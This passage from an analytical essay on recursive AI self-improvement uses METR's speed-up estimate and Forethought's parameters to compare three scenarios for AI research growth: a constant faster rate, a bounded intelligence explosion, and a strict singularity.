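Two reasonable readings of the same data therefore lead to opposite answers. If METR is right that AI caused most of the speed-up at Anthropic, the second version is too pessimistic about present conditions, because faster research produced faster progress without unusually fast growth in training compute. AI may have helped by catching errors before experiments ran or by choosing better experiments. These savings could run out, although METR saw no obvious bottleneck in the next year.

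Over a longer period, more chips would have to come from factories, and more electricity from grids that already have trouble meeting demand from data centres. Neither factories nor grids can expand as quickly as software can improve. Better AI might loosen these limits by earning more revenue to buy computers, but this is a second feedback loop with its own returns. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves estimating when that loop would sustain acceleration to future research.

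### Three ways the growth rate could change

Suppose AI progress is now twice as fast as before. It might stay at that speed. Two years' worth of progress at the old rate would take one year, and so would the next two years' worth. Growth would still be exponential, but with a shorter doubling time. This could happen if AI's contribution to research grew just quickly enough to offset the increasing difficulty of the problems. It would not be an intelligence explosion in Good's sense, because each improvement would not make the next one come faster. It could be a singularity only in Chalmers's loose sense, if people could not keep up.

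Suppose instead that the pace doubles again after every two years' worth of progress. The first two take one year, the next two take six months and the next two take three months. If the pace then stops rising, because software is near its ceiling or experiments can't run any faster, AI will have made six years' worth of progress in 21 months. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how such a period could end as research gets harder. The time needed to train and test each new model also limits how quickly AI can improve itself. Growth of this kind would be an intelligence explosion in Good's sense while it lasted, and it could transform a great deal, but it would never become infinite. Forethought's median estimate leads to an outcome of this type.

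If nothing stopped the pace from rising, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years, as in Yudkowsky's example of the self-improving designers. Only this case leads to a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. No real system could get there, so the practical question is how far away the limits are. The most favourable values in Forethought's ranges are a ceiling 10^16 times above the starting point and an r of 3.6. With those values, r would stay above 1 for nearly three-quarters of the doublings, and software would become more than 10^11 times as efficient before progress began to slow.

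A pace that keeps rising and one that later stops rising would look the same for the first 21 months. METR's estimate covers twelve months, which is too short to distinguish either of them from a single step up to a faster constant rate. A second measurement would help, particularly if training compute had kept growing at its old rate in the meantime. A pace still about twice the old one would suggest a single step, while a pace three or four times the old one would suggest that the loop had become self-reinforcing.
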